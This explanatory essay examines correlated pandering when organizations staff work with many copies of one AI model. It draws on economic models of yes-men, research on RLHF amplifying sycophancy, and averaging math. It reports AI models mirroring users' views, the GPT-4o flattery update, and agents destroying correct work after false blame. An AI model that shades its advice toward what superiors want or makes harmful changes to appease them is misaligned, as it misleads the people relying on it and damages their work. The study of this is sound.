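# Correlated Pandering in Organizations Staffed by Copies of One AI Model

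## What it means to staff an organization with copies of one model

Correlated pandering occurs when many subordinates shade their advice toward a superior's wishes in the same way. Employees have always done some of this, and economists have modelled it for decades. It matters for AI because organizations now give work to groups of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, and the agents in a group often run on the same model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described Anthropic products that already worked this way. Claude Research coordinates several instances of one model, and Claude Code, a coding tool, delegates subtasks to subagents. In the economists' work, subordinates differ in character, knowledge, or both, and an organization staffed from a single AI model gives up much of that variety.

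A director who favours opening a second factory asks twenty analysts whether it would be profitable. Suppose first that the analysts are people. Several know that she likes the plan and lean toward it, and one of them, who wants a promotion, leans heavily. Two are close to retirement and write what they think. Another spent years at a company that lost money on a similar factory, and a few have never noticed the director's preference. Their reports lean her way on the whole, but by different amounts. This variation is useful to her because if fourteen analysts recommend the factory and six advise against it, she can ask the six why.

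Now suppose that the analysts are twenty copies of one AI model. Each receives the same file and the same covering note, in which the director's enthusiasm is plain, and all twenty recommend the factory. That would be strong evidence if the twenty had reached their view separately. But if one copy leans toward the director, the other nineteen lean too, by about the same amount, and counting heads will not tell her whether the plan is good or the lean is common. (Twenty frightened people might also all say yes. Fear has to reach each of them, though, while the copies arrive with the lean built in.)

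Pandering here means shading a report or proposal toward what one thinks the evaluator wants and away from one's own best judgment. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the subordinate's output. It could be the director in the example, a manager agent that checks other agents' work, or a reward model, which is a program that scores a model's outputs in place of human judges during training. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person or agent it answers to. Agreeing with a sound plan is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something that called for correction or qualification.

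Approval training rewards a model for outputs that human or AI raters prefer. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text (pre-training), then train it on curated examples of requests and good responses (instruction tuning), and finally on raters' choices between rival answers. Many researchers have blamed this last stage for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage and found that the tendency was largely in place before approval training. On every benchmark, the instruction-tuned versions scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as the versions that had gone through approval training. The origin of the tendency matters less for an organization of copies, because whichever stage produced it, it ends up in the weights that every copy shares.

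### What copies share and what can differ

Copies are agents that run on the same model weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Given some text, the weights determine a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two copies given exactly the same text therefore start with the same probabilities, and their answers differ only because of random selection. Any other difference in how copies behave comes from their instructions, their roles, the documents and earlier conversation they have seen, or the tools they can use. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives much the same account, in which agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software that supplies the model's input and runs its tools),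 and the underlying model.

That report, published in August 2026, gives examples of what happens when all three are alike. In an early version of one experiment, thirty agents on the same model started at the same moment to build a computer game together. Programmers usually begin such a job by opening a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, which they can name as they like. Eighteen of the thirty agents named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where the agents had no guidance on subject matter, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents each to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, a translator for a programming language that can translate its own code. The agents could have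 talked to one another and agreed to build different things, but they didn't, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

These are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people out of thirty would have chosen the same branch name. The agents also had no superior whose opinion they knew and could echo. The episodes do show that, despite random sampling, agents can make very similar choices even when their options are practically unlimited. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and because they presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

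Other researchers have measured how much variety the draw contributes. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, fifty times each, and scored how similar in meaning the answers to each prompt were, with 1 as the maximum. Two answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the earlier paper *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), points out that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format whatever they assert. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The human answers that Davey and colleagues used partly meet this objection, since the people responded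 to the same prompts. The comparison is still uneven, because one person cannot answer the same question fifty times without remembering earlier answers.

Giving the copies different roles varies their answers less than a manager might hope. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models, most of them small, 1,144 detailed personas that drew on 26 attributes such as age, country, political leaning and hobbies, and had each persona fill in a personality questionnaire. For seven of the eight models, the answers were more alike than those of 2,058 real people, and adding more personas did not close the gap. On a set of 131 moral questions, a persona's political ideology accounted for at most half a percent of the variation in answers. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

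### Three ways to staff the twenty desks

The agreement of the director's twenty analysts is stronger evidence under some staffing arrangements than others. In the simplest arrangement, used in the example, all the analysts are copies with the same information. They differ only through random sampling, so the twentieth report adds little to the first. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that read invented documents and reported on them. The errors in repeated readings of one document had a correlation of 0.719, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A program then combined the reports as if they were independent. Adding reports on the same document made its stated range of uncertainty far too narrow. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with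 thirty-two.

Copies of a more accurate model still tend to make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models infer the hidden aims or habits of a teammate. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model. But the chance that three observers on the same model would all misread the teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%. People showed a milder version of the same pattern.

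Copies with different information are likely to be more useful. The director could give one analyst the supplier contracts, another the sales forecasts and a third the local wage data. The copies would still share reading habits, but each would have evidence the others lacked. In Bara's experiment, the overconfidence disappeared as the number of separate documents behind a fixed number of reports rose from one to sixteen. But nobody in that experiment was hoping for a particular answer. Using separate documents reduces the effect of misreading any one of them, but it doesn't reduce a bias toward the answer the director wants, because every copy has that bias whatever it reads.

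The director could also hire agents that run on different models from different developers. These agents would not share weights, but their errors would not be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that models' errors are correlated, and more so when the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, according to a summary in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, which warns that systems with nominally different models can still form a monoculture. Models with different names can also be closely related. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that had the same base model and training procedure and differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a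 correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same pool.

### A shared error and a shared wish to please

Suppose that the factory will return 4% a year, but that the copies would estimate 6% without hearing anyone's opinion, because something in their training leads them to underestimate building costs. That two-point error is shared by all the copies and is the same whoever asks. If the director mentions that she expects 12%, and each copy gives her opinion a quarter of the weight in its report, all twenty copies report 7.5%. If a sceptical finance chief who expects a 0% return asks instead, they all report 4.5%, which is closer to the true figure. Pandering (here, a pattern in what the model writes, whatever it may or may not feel) moves the estimate toward the evaluator's opinion, so it can raise or lower the estimate depending on who asks.

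Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, built a test that separates an assistant's own opinions from sycophancy. A simulated user discussed 38 topics, from the death penalty to vaccine safety, with each of 13 AI assistants, once as an undecided person, once as a supporter of a claim and once as an opponent. If the assistant reached the same verdict all three times, the researchers recorded it as the assistant's own position. If it sided with both the supporter and the opponent, they recorded sycophancy. The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a case without asking. Models varied widely; when the user argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on 7.9% of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 94.7%. When an organization staffs itself with copies of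 one model, its choice of model sets this tendency for every worker, whereas human staff would inevitably vary.

The tendency to please is also fairly stable from one run to the next. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) presented 1,000 personal conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model cleared whichever party was speaking. Three fresh runs on the public chat sites of four assistants gave the same result in 91.4% of cases. So if one copy sides with the speaker, another copy in the same setting very probably will too. But the setting can matter a great deal. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the interface that software developers use, and in 43.0% through the public chat site. Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the two services caused the gap, but it is too large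 for the model's name alone to be a reliable guide to how copies will behave in an organization.

A copy also needs some clue to what the evaluator wants before it can pander. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. The director might therefore get more candid answers by keeping her covering note out of the file. She could also send half the copies a note that favours the factory and half a note that opposes it, and check whether the reports agree with the notes. This would reveal pandering but not the error about building costs, because both halves would make it. Since pandering depends on what each copy knows about its evaluator, it need not be correlated across copies. Twenty copies that report to twenty managers with different opinions would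 be biased in different directions, and some of the biases might cancel out. The director's case is worse because all twenty copies report to her and know what she hopes to hear.

Most of the economic models start from subordinates who are more independent of one another than copies of one model are. The Condorcet jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting a majority, assumes that each person's error is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. Models of herding give each person private evidence with independent noise. Models of pay based on relative performance allow for luck that affects all workers at once, but assume that each worker also has some individual luck. Even Canice Prendergast's model of the "yes man" starts with a subordinate who has observed something himself.

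## Why a subordinate panders: pay for agreement and training on approval

A worker may tell his superior what she wants to hear because his pay depends on it, and she may have good reasons for paying him that way. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this happens in firms that judge work by a supervisor's opinion. Suppose the director with the factory plan employs one human analyst and will never learn what the factory would have earned. He has little reason to spend three weeks on the costs unless his pay depends on what he writes, so she pays him more when his figure is close to her own rough estimate. This rewards careful work because both figures estimate the same return, and care will usually bring his closer to hers.

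*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes the model. A boss needs to estimate a number. An employee can work to get a signal of that number, and the harder he works, the less noisy the signal. The boss has a noisier estimate of her own and rewards the employee for coming close to it. If he also learns something about her estimate, perhaps from a remark in the corridor, he mixes that information into his report because it helps him predict the figure she will compare the report with. The information is no use to her, because she already knows her own estimate.

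### What a vague hint does to a report

Suppose the errors in the analyst's signal, the director's estimate and the hint are independent and each follow a bell curve, and the analyst knows nothing else about the factory. Suppose also that his bonus shrinks with the squared distance between the return he reports and her estimate. He then earns the most by reporting his best guess of her estimate, which differs from his best guess of the return.

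The size of each error can be expressed as a variance, the average squared error. Let the analyst's own signal have a variance of 1 (it is typically off by one percentage point), the director's estimate a variance of 4 (two points), and the hint a variance of 15 (almost four points, so he has only a vague idea of what she thinks). The weight he gives to the hint is

λ = (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 15) = 0.25.

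A quarter of his report comes from a rumour. If he cared only about getting the return right, he would give the rumour a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. He gives it more because the bonus rewards him for reproducing the director's error along with the truth. Even if he knew the return exactly, he would give the rumour a weight of 4/19, about 0.21.

A clearer hint makes matters worse. If the director announces her estimate, the hint has no noise, λ rises to 1 and the analyst repeats her figure back to her. A clearer hint also weakens his reason to work, because in this version the payoff from a more accurate signal is proportional to (1 − λ)². Even the vague hint removes 44% of that payoff. Overcoming Bias makes the same point about the extreme case, where a boss who reveals his estimate before the work begins can no longer use this kind of pay to encourage effort.

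To correct for the shading, the director needs to know both how much weight the analyst gave her hint and what estimate he took from it. Suppose she knows that the hint makes up a quarter of his report, but not what he heard. His own finding is 6% and her estimate is 12%, but he believes she expects 16%, so he reports 8.5%. She assumes he heard 12%, subtracts a quarter of that from his report and divides the rest by three quarters, which gives her 7.3% instead of 6%. Prendergast concluded that the incentive to conform causes inefficiency even when workers are indifferent to risk, and that it is likely to make firms centralize more of their decisions.

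He also concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. In the numerical version, the formula for λ does not contain the size of the bonus. A small bonus distorts the report about as much as a large one, because the analyst earns either by guessing the director's estimate. (A large bonus induces more effort, which lowers λ a little.) With flat pay, the analyst gains nothing by shading his report and may as well write what he thinks, but he also has less reason to gather information. The firm has to choose between a modest amount of honest information and a larger amount biased toward the boss's view. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly concluded that firms respond to supervisors who play favourites by making pay less sensitive to performance.

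Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. In the numerical version, the director might do this by asking the analyst for both his own finding and the figure he believes she expects. She would then combine them herself, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and pay him according to how close the result comes to her estimate. Since she does the shading, he gains nothing by doing it first. However, she would need to know all three variances, and he would have to be willing to write down what he thinks she wants to hear.

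### One number for pandering

For most purposes a simpler formula will do:

report = (1 − λ) × own signal + λ × superior's opinion.

The own signal is what the subordinate would report without knowing the superior's view, and λ is the pandering weight. The copies that reported 7.5% instead of their own 6% because the director expected 12% had a λ of 0.25. The formula leaves out the noise in the hint and treats λ as fixed, however extreme the opinion. It also counts all the weight on the superior's opinion as pandering, even though that opinion may be informative. This is reasonable if the superior wants to know what the subordinate found, since she can add her own opinion afterwards.

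Twenty human analysts would each have a different λ and would each have overheard a different remark, whereas copies with the same instructions share one λ and have all read the same covering note. Averaging the copies' reports would not remove the director's influence, but if she knew that λ was 0.25, she could correct 7.5% back to 6%. This is an advantage of copies over people, provided that λ is stable enough to measure once and reuse.

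*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) comes closest to measuring λ. It tested 18 models on about 11,000 prompts covering 349 factual claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. Two AI judges estimated how probable each user and each answer made the claim sound. The score is the slope of the answer's estimate on the user's, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which going from 95% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%). A score of 20 means that the answer moves a fifth as far as the user does. For example, if a model with that score gives an undecided user an answer that implies 50%, its answer to a user who sounds 88% sure would imply about 60%.

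In conversation, the leading models scored between roughly 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). The scores rose to between 17 and 70 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, with Claude Fable 5 going from about 0 to 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the increase isn't just ordinary obedience. Subordinates mostly receive tasks, so the higher scores are more relevant to an organization. The director's correction also looks doubtful, because the same copies can have one λ when she asks a question and another when she gives an order. Even the wording matters. Two AI systems wrote the prompts, and in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one system's prompts than on the other's.

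### How approval training raises agreement

A language model receives no bonus, but training it on human approval can reward agreement in much the same way. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia traced how a bias passes from the people who rate answers to the model that produces them in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

Developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices between pairs of answers, often with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the share of comparisons an answer wins into a difference in score. Suppose that in 73% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The endorsing answer then scores one unit higher. Raters may favour it because it seems kinder, or because they share the false belief. If shared false beliefs matter much, the bias should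 be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture.

The reward model can learn this bias towards agreement both with users who support a policy and with users who oppose it. A majority of raters can prefer agreement without producing the bias, because a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly prefer correction can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer agreement.

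In the next stage, training pushes the model toward answers with high reward, while a penalty for change keeps it close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The tilt, β, measures how strongly training favors answers with high reward.

Suppose that before this stage the model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, that every endorsing answer scores one unit higher than every correcting answer, and that β is 1. The odds of endorsement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 1.17, a probability of 54%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting rates and stronger training.

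| Rate of endorsement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

Mild training has little effect on a model that hardly ever endorsed the belief beforehand. It causes the largest shifts on questions where the model wavers, which are also the ones a director is most likely to want advice on.

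Every copy has the new rate. If the director held the false belief and asked twenty copies about it, eleven would endorse it on average, up from six before training. Chance determines which copies endorse it, so replacing those copies would not help.

Selection can have the same effect without further training. In a method called best-of-N, a program draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. If every endorsing answer outscores every correcting one, a model that endorses 30% of the time will supply an endorsement 83% of the time when the program draws five answers. A director does the same thing when she reads five reports and keeps the one she likes best.

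Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions in which the user was mistaken, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the number of draws grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Whether approval training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the reward gaps.

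### Base models already give in

Other researchers doubt that the problem begins with approval training. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) with their base models, which had only been pre-trained. They used multiple-choice questions that both versions of a model answered correctly and with high confidence on their own. They then showed each model arguments from three other AI models for the same wrong answer and counted how often it switched.

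In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model gave in at least as often as the tuned one. Under one form of pressure, Qwen's base model switched its answer on 92% of questions and its tuned version on 38%, so the later training made it much more resistant. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy was largely in place before approval training.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also examined the tuned Llama model's internal features and found that pressure made some less active and others more active. When they restored the weakened features to normal, the probability of the wrong answer fell by about 16 percentage points. Resetting the strengthened ones made almost no difference. The pressure seems to have worked mainly by suppressing the model's ordinary reasoning about the question rather than by activating a separate mechanism for flattery.

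These small models faced peers who gave wrong answers to exam questions, which differs from facing a director with a favourite plan. The same Llama model switched less often when a user insisted on the wrong answer (44% of questions) than when three named peers agreed on it (76%). A base model may give in without deferring to anyone, because it predicts how a text will continue, and after three speakers have agreed on an answer, a fourth will often repeat it.

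The two accounts can both be right. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe amplifies a model's existing tendency to agree (the 30% in the worked example) but doesn't explain where that tendency came from. The mechanism reduces agreement wherever correction earns the higher reward, as it did on most of their prompts, so it is consistent with a tuned model resisting pressure better than its base model. The base-model results are evidence against the idea that unbiased raters would be enough to produce candid copies. They also make it less likely that an organization could avoid the problem by mixing models from several developers, since all four families gave way under at least some of the pressure.

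### One update, every copy

Approval training can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised plainly bad ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI said on May 2 that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A user who rates a reply to his own message both writes the prompt and judges the answer, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias. The episode doesn't prove their conjecture, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

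OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering for everyone who used it, and no unchanged copies were left in the same product to make the new behaviour stand out. An employer couldn't make its entire workforce more flattering over a weekend. If it introduced a new bonus scheme, some employees would ignore it, some would need months to notice what it rewarded, and a few would complain. OpenAI also reversed the change within days by restoring the earlier version, but a firm that has encouraged yes-men for ten years can't go back to the staff it had before.

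### Ambition and habit

Prendergast's analyst shades his report because doing so raises his pay. If the director moves him to a flat salary, he immediately loses that reason. A copy of a language model has no salary, and any tendency it has to agree is already in its weights when the organization starts using it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes a similar distinction: human sycophancy is deliberate and serves a goal, while a model's sycophancy comes from its design, its training data and what its training rewarded. So a remedy that works on ambition, such as a flat salary or a promise that nobody will suffer for bad news, won't affect a copy unless reading about it happens to change the copy's output.

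The contrast with people is not absolute, because they form habits too. An analyst who has spent twenty years under touchy bosses may keep flattering them on a flat salary. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) also models pandering that needs no payment for agreement. In the model, an adviser knows more than his superior about several projects and wants nearly the same things as she does. She can also reject them all, but he doesn't take account of what she would gain by that. Because he wants something approved, he recommends the project that will look better to her, sometimes when another would be better for both of them. A copy whose task is to win approval for a plan could do the same.

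A trained tendency to pander can also affect an agent's actions, where a mistake does more harm than a slanted report. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond when someone falsely blames correct work for a problem. In each of 365 tasks, the accusation came after the agent had either completed the work or taken over work that was already correct. The files supported the existing work, but the facts that would have settled the matter were in outside systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

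All 14 models in Mao and colleagues' main test sometimes damaged correct work, from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, the head of infrastructure blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off the site's secure connections, but removed it anyway. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. When stronger models did damage, they had mostly found the evidence that supported the work and acted against it. An accusation from someone in authority did more harm than the other kinds of pressure compared.

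The study had no human comparison group, and plenty of junior engineers would also undo their work if the head of infrastructure blamed it for an outage. But the agents had no job to protect. Their behavior also varied with their circumstances. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs with one agent program and in 43% with another. For two other models, an instruction not to reverse verified work without new evidence that the agent could check itself cut the share of runs with damaged work from 42% to 13%. So a well-chosen rule may partly reduce this tendency, even though no contract can.

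### Remedies at the source

The simplest remedy is for the superior to keep her opinion to herself, as when the director leaves her covering note out of the file. Overcoming Bias draws this lesson from Prendergast's model, then objects that real bosses instead make their views plain and encourage staff to talk to one another. It suggests that some bosses want to show dominance, and that others expect their own bosses to judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

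An organization of copies can carry out this remedy more thoroughly than a human office can. A fresh copy knows only what is in its file, whereas a human analyst may have heard the director praise the factory at lunch. A manager agent that passes the work down may put the opinion back in, so someone has to check its instructions too. Deleting the director's stated view may still not be enough. Shapira and colleagues point out that a prompt can also convey a belief through its tone or the way it frames a question. A subordinate asked "How soon would the second factory pay for itself?" can guess that the director hopes it will. Withholding what the superior knows can also waste time, because the subordinate may repeat work the superior has already done.

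Another remedy is to reward results that someone can check. If the director will eventually learn the factory's actual return, she can pay the analyst for coming close to that figure rather than to her own estimate. In the numerical version, this reduces the weight he gives to the rumour from 0.25 to 0.05, the weight it deserves as evidence. Nyman and Cummins reached a compatible conclusion in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor's opinion is strong beforehand and little information arrives afterwards.

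Developers can do something similar in training by rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests or its proof satisfies a proof checker. Such a reward favours agreement only if someone has specified the check badly. But no checker exists for most of the advice a director wants, and it may take ten years to find out whether advice about a factory was right. Also, while a new pay scheme can change what a human analyst writes next week, better rewards don't affect the copies until the developer retrains the model.

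Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible (by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions) while keeping it from endorsing false beliefs more often than it did before training. In the worked example, a penalty of one unit exactly cancels the extra reward for agreement and brings the rate of false endorsements back from 54% to 30%.

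The penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement, and it should apply only where the user is wrong. Answers often convey agreement through their tone or what they leave out, so any real detector will make mistakes, and a model in training may learn to exploit them. Earlier work did reduce sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but Shapira and colleagues left testing their own minimal version to later research. Even a perfect version would remove only the sycophancy that approval training added, leaving the starting rate, which is 30% in the worked example.

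## What averaging over many copies does and does not cancel

If the director can't remove her copies' lean at its source, she might try to reduce it by averaging answers from more copies. This often works with people. As Douven explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), forecasters make partly independent errors, and averaging cancels those errors while keeping the information that the forecasters share. A little algebra shows that how much error averaging can remove for copies depends on how much of their error they have in common.

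### The error of an average

Suppose the second factory will cost $100 million to build, and the director asks n analysts to estimate the cost. Each analyst's error has two parts. The first is a bias, b, which is the same for every analyst on every project of this kind. The second varies from project to project, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The varying parts of any two analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ.

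Averaging the reports leaves b untouched. The varying parts partly cancel. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the averaged estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding more reports shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/n. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) splits the error of a panel of AI models in much the same way, into a squared average error and the variation that remains after averaging.

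The effective number expresses the loss in terms of independent reports. The varying part of an average of m independent reports has a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. The table uses a bias of $4 million and a standard deviation of $10 million.

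| Number of reports | Mean squared error, ρ = 0 | Mean squared error, ρ = 0.6 | Effective number, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 116 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 36 | 84 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 17 | 76 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 76 | 1.7 |

With independent errors, the average of twenty reports is typically off by $4.6 million (the square root of 21), and most of that is the bias. With a correlation of 0.6, it is typically off by $8.8 million, not much better than the $10.8 million of a single report. The effective number does not depend on b, so twenty reports with independent errors have an effective number of 20 even if all of them are biased in the same direction.

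### Pandering as a bias and as a correlation

The $4 million bias could come entirely from pandering. Suppose the director expects the factory to cost $90 million, which is $10 million too low, and the copies have a pandering weight λ of 0.4. Each report then contains 40% of her error. The average is about $96 million, and adding more copies does not reduce the $4 million error.

If the director underestimates every project, the copies' lean toward her view always has the same sign and is part of their average error, b. If she underestimates factories but overestimates warehouses, the lean averages out over many projects, and a check of the copies' average error would miss it. The lean still raises ρ, the correlation between the copies' errors, because all the copies share it on any one project.

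For example, suppose that the copies' own errors are independent, and that the copies' errors and the director's each have a standard deviation of 10. If λ is 0.4, a copy's own error contributes 0.6² × 100 = 36 to the variance of its report, and the director's error contributes 0.4² × 100 = 16. All the reports share the director's error, so the correlation between any two is 16/52, or about 0.31. Pandering alone therefore makes twenty reports equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones.

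Averaging also leaves a bias when human analysts all pander. If twenty people have an average λ of 0.4, their average report is wrong by about 4, and hiring twenty more like them won't reduce that error. With people, though, the director gets variety around the average. In an extreme case, eight of the twenty repeat her $90 million and twelve write what they think. The eight identical figures would be easy to notice, and the other twelve reports would be unbiased by her view.

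Most yes-men are less obvious. Suppose ten analysts are honest and ten have a λ of 0.8. The two groups' averages will differ by about $8 million. If the varying parts of the analysts' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $10 million, chance typically produces a gap of $4.5 million. The director would have grounds for suspicion after one project and a strong case after four similar ones. She would still need a way to sort the analysts into groups, such as knowing who wants a promotion. Twenty copies with the same λ and the same covering note would include no honest group to compare with the rest.

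### Subtracting a known bias

If the director knows λ and what the copies took her opinion to be, a uniform bias is the easiest kind to remove from numerical reports, since she can subtract it. In the example, she computes (96 − 0.4 × 90) / 0.6 and gets the original 100.

Copies also make λ easier to measure with the test that uses two opposing covering notes. Suppose ten copies read that the director expects $90 million and ten others read that the director expects $110 million. If the second group's average is $8 million higher, λ is 8/20, or 0.4. Errors that all the copies share cancel in the comparison, so a high correlation makes the measurement more precise. With σ at 10 and ρ at 0.6, the standard error of λ is 0.14 for twenty copies and 0.045 for two hundred.

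After the subtraction, however, dividing by 0.6 magnifies whatever error remains. The correction lowers the mean squared error of the average of twenty reports from 21 to 14 if the copies' errors are independent, but raises it from 78 to 172 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. It rises in the second case because the director's opinion, although wrong by 10, was closer to the truth than the copies' unshaded average would typically have been. She should therefore treat the corrected figure as what the copies found and weigh it against her own estimate, rather than adopt it outright.

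If she doesn't know λ, she can't make the correction. An average of $96 million could mean that the copies' own estimate was 100 and λ is 0.4, that it was 98 and λ is 0.25, or that it was 96 and the copies didn't pander at all. If she guesses that λ is 0.6, she adjusts the figure to 105, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected average. The results of Botas and colleagues suggest that even a measured λ may not hold for a different kind of request.

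Yes/no reports are even less useful. Suppose the factory is worth building only if it costs less than $97 million. A copy whose own estimate is $100 million shades it to $96 million and recommends building. With λ at 0.4, it would do the same if its own estimate were anything below $101.7 million. The director therefore can't tell from twenty recommendations to build whether the copies' own estimate was $80 million or $101 million, and she has no figure to correct. If random sampling splits the vote, the split indicates something about how close the shaded estimates are to the limit, but she can use it only if she also knows how much the estimates vary. A recommendation against building is more informative, because it means that the copies' own estimate was above $101.7 million. She would do better to ask the copies for cost estimates instead of votes.

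### When a majority vote makes things worse

Developers often run a model several times on one question and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Like identical copies in a poll, the runs differ only through random sampling, so adding more only makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Taking the majority answer from 11 runs lowers the probability of error to 0.08 if each run errs with a probability of 0.3, but raises it to 0.92 if each run errs with a probability of 0.7.

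A model's average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model errs on 10% of the easier two thirds of questions and 70% of the harder third, for an overall error rate of 30%. If each copy instead had an independent 30% chance of error on every question, a majority vote of 11 copies would cut the rate to 8%. With the uneven error rates, the vote removes nearly all the errors on the easier questions but adds errors on the harder ones, and the overall rate rises to 31%.

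Pandering can move a question from the group where voting helps to the group where it hurts. A copy that would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time may do so only 30% of the time after reading an enthusiastic covering note. A vote among many such copies then makes the wrong answer nearly certain, even though each copy leans only moderately toward it.

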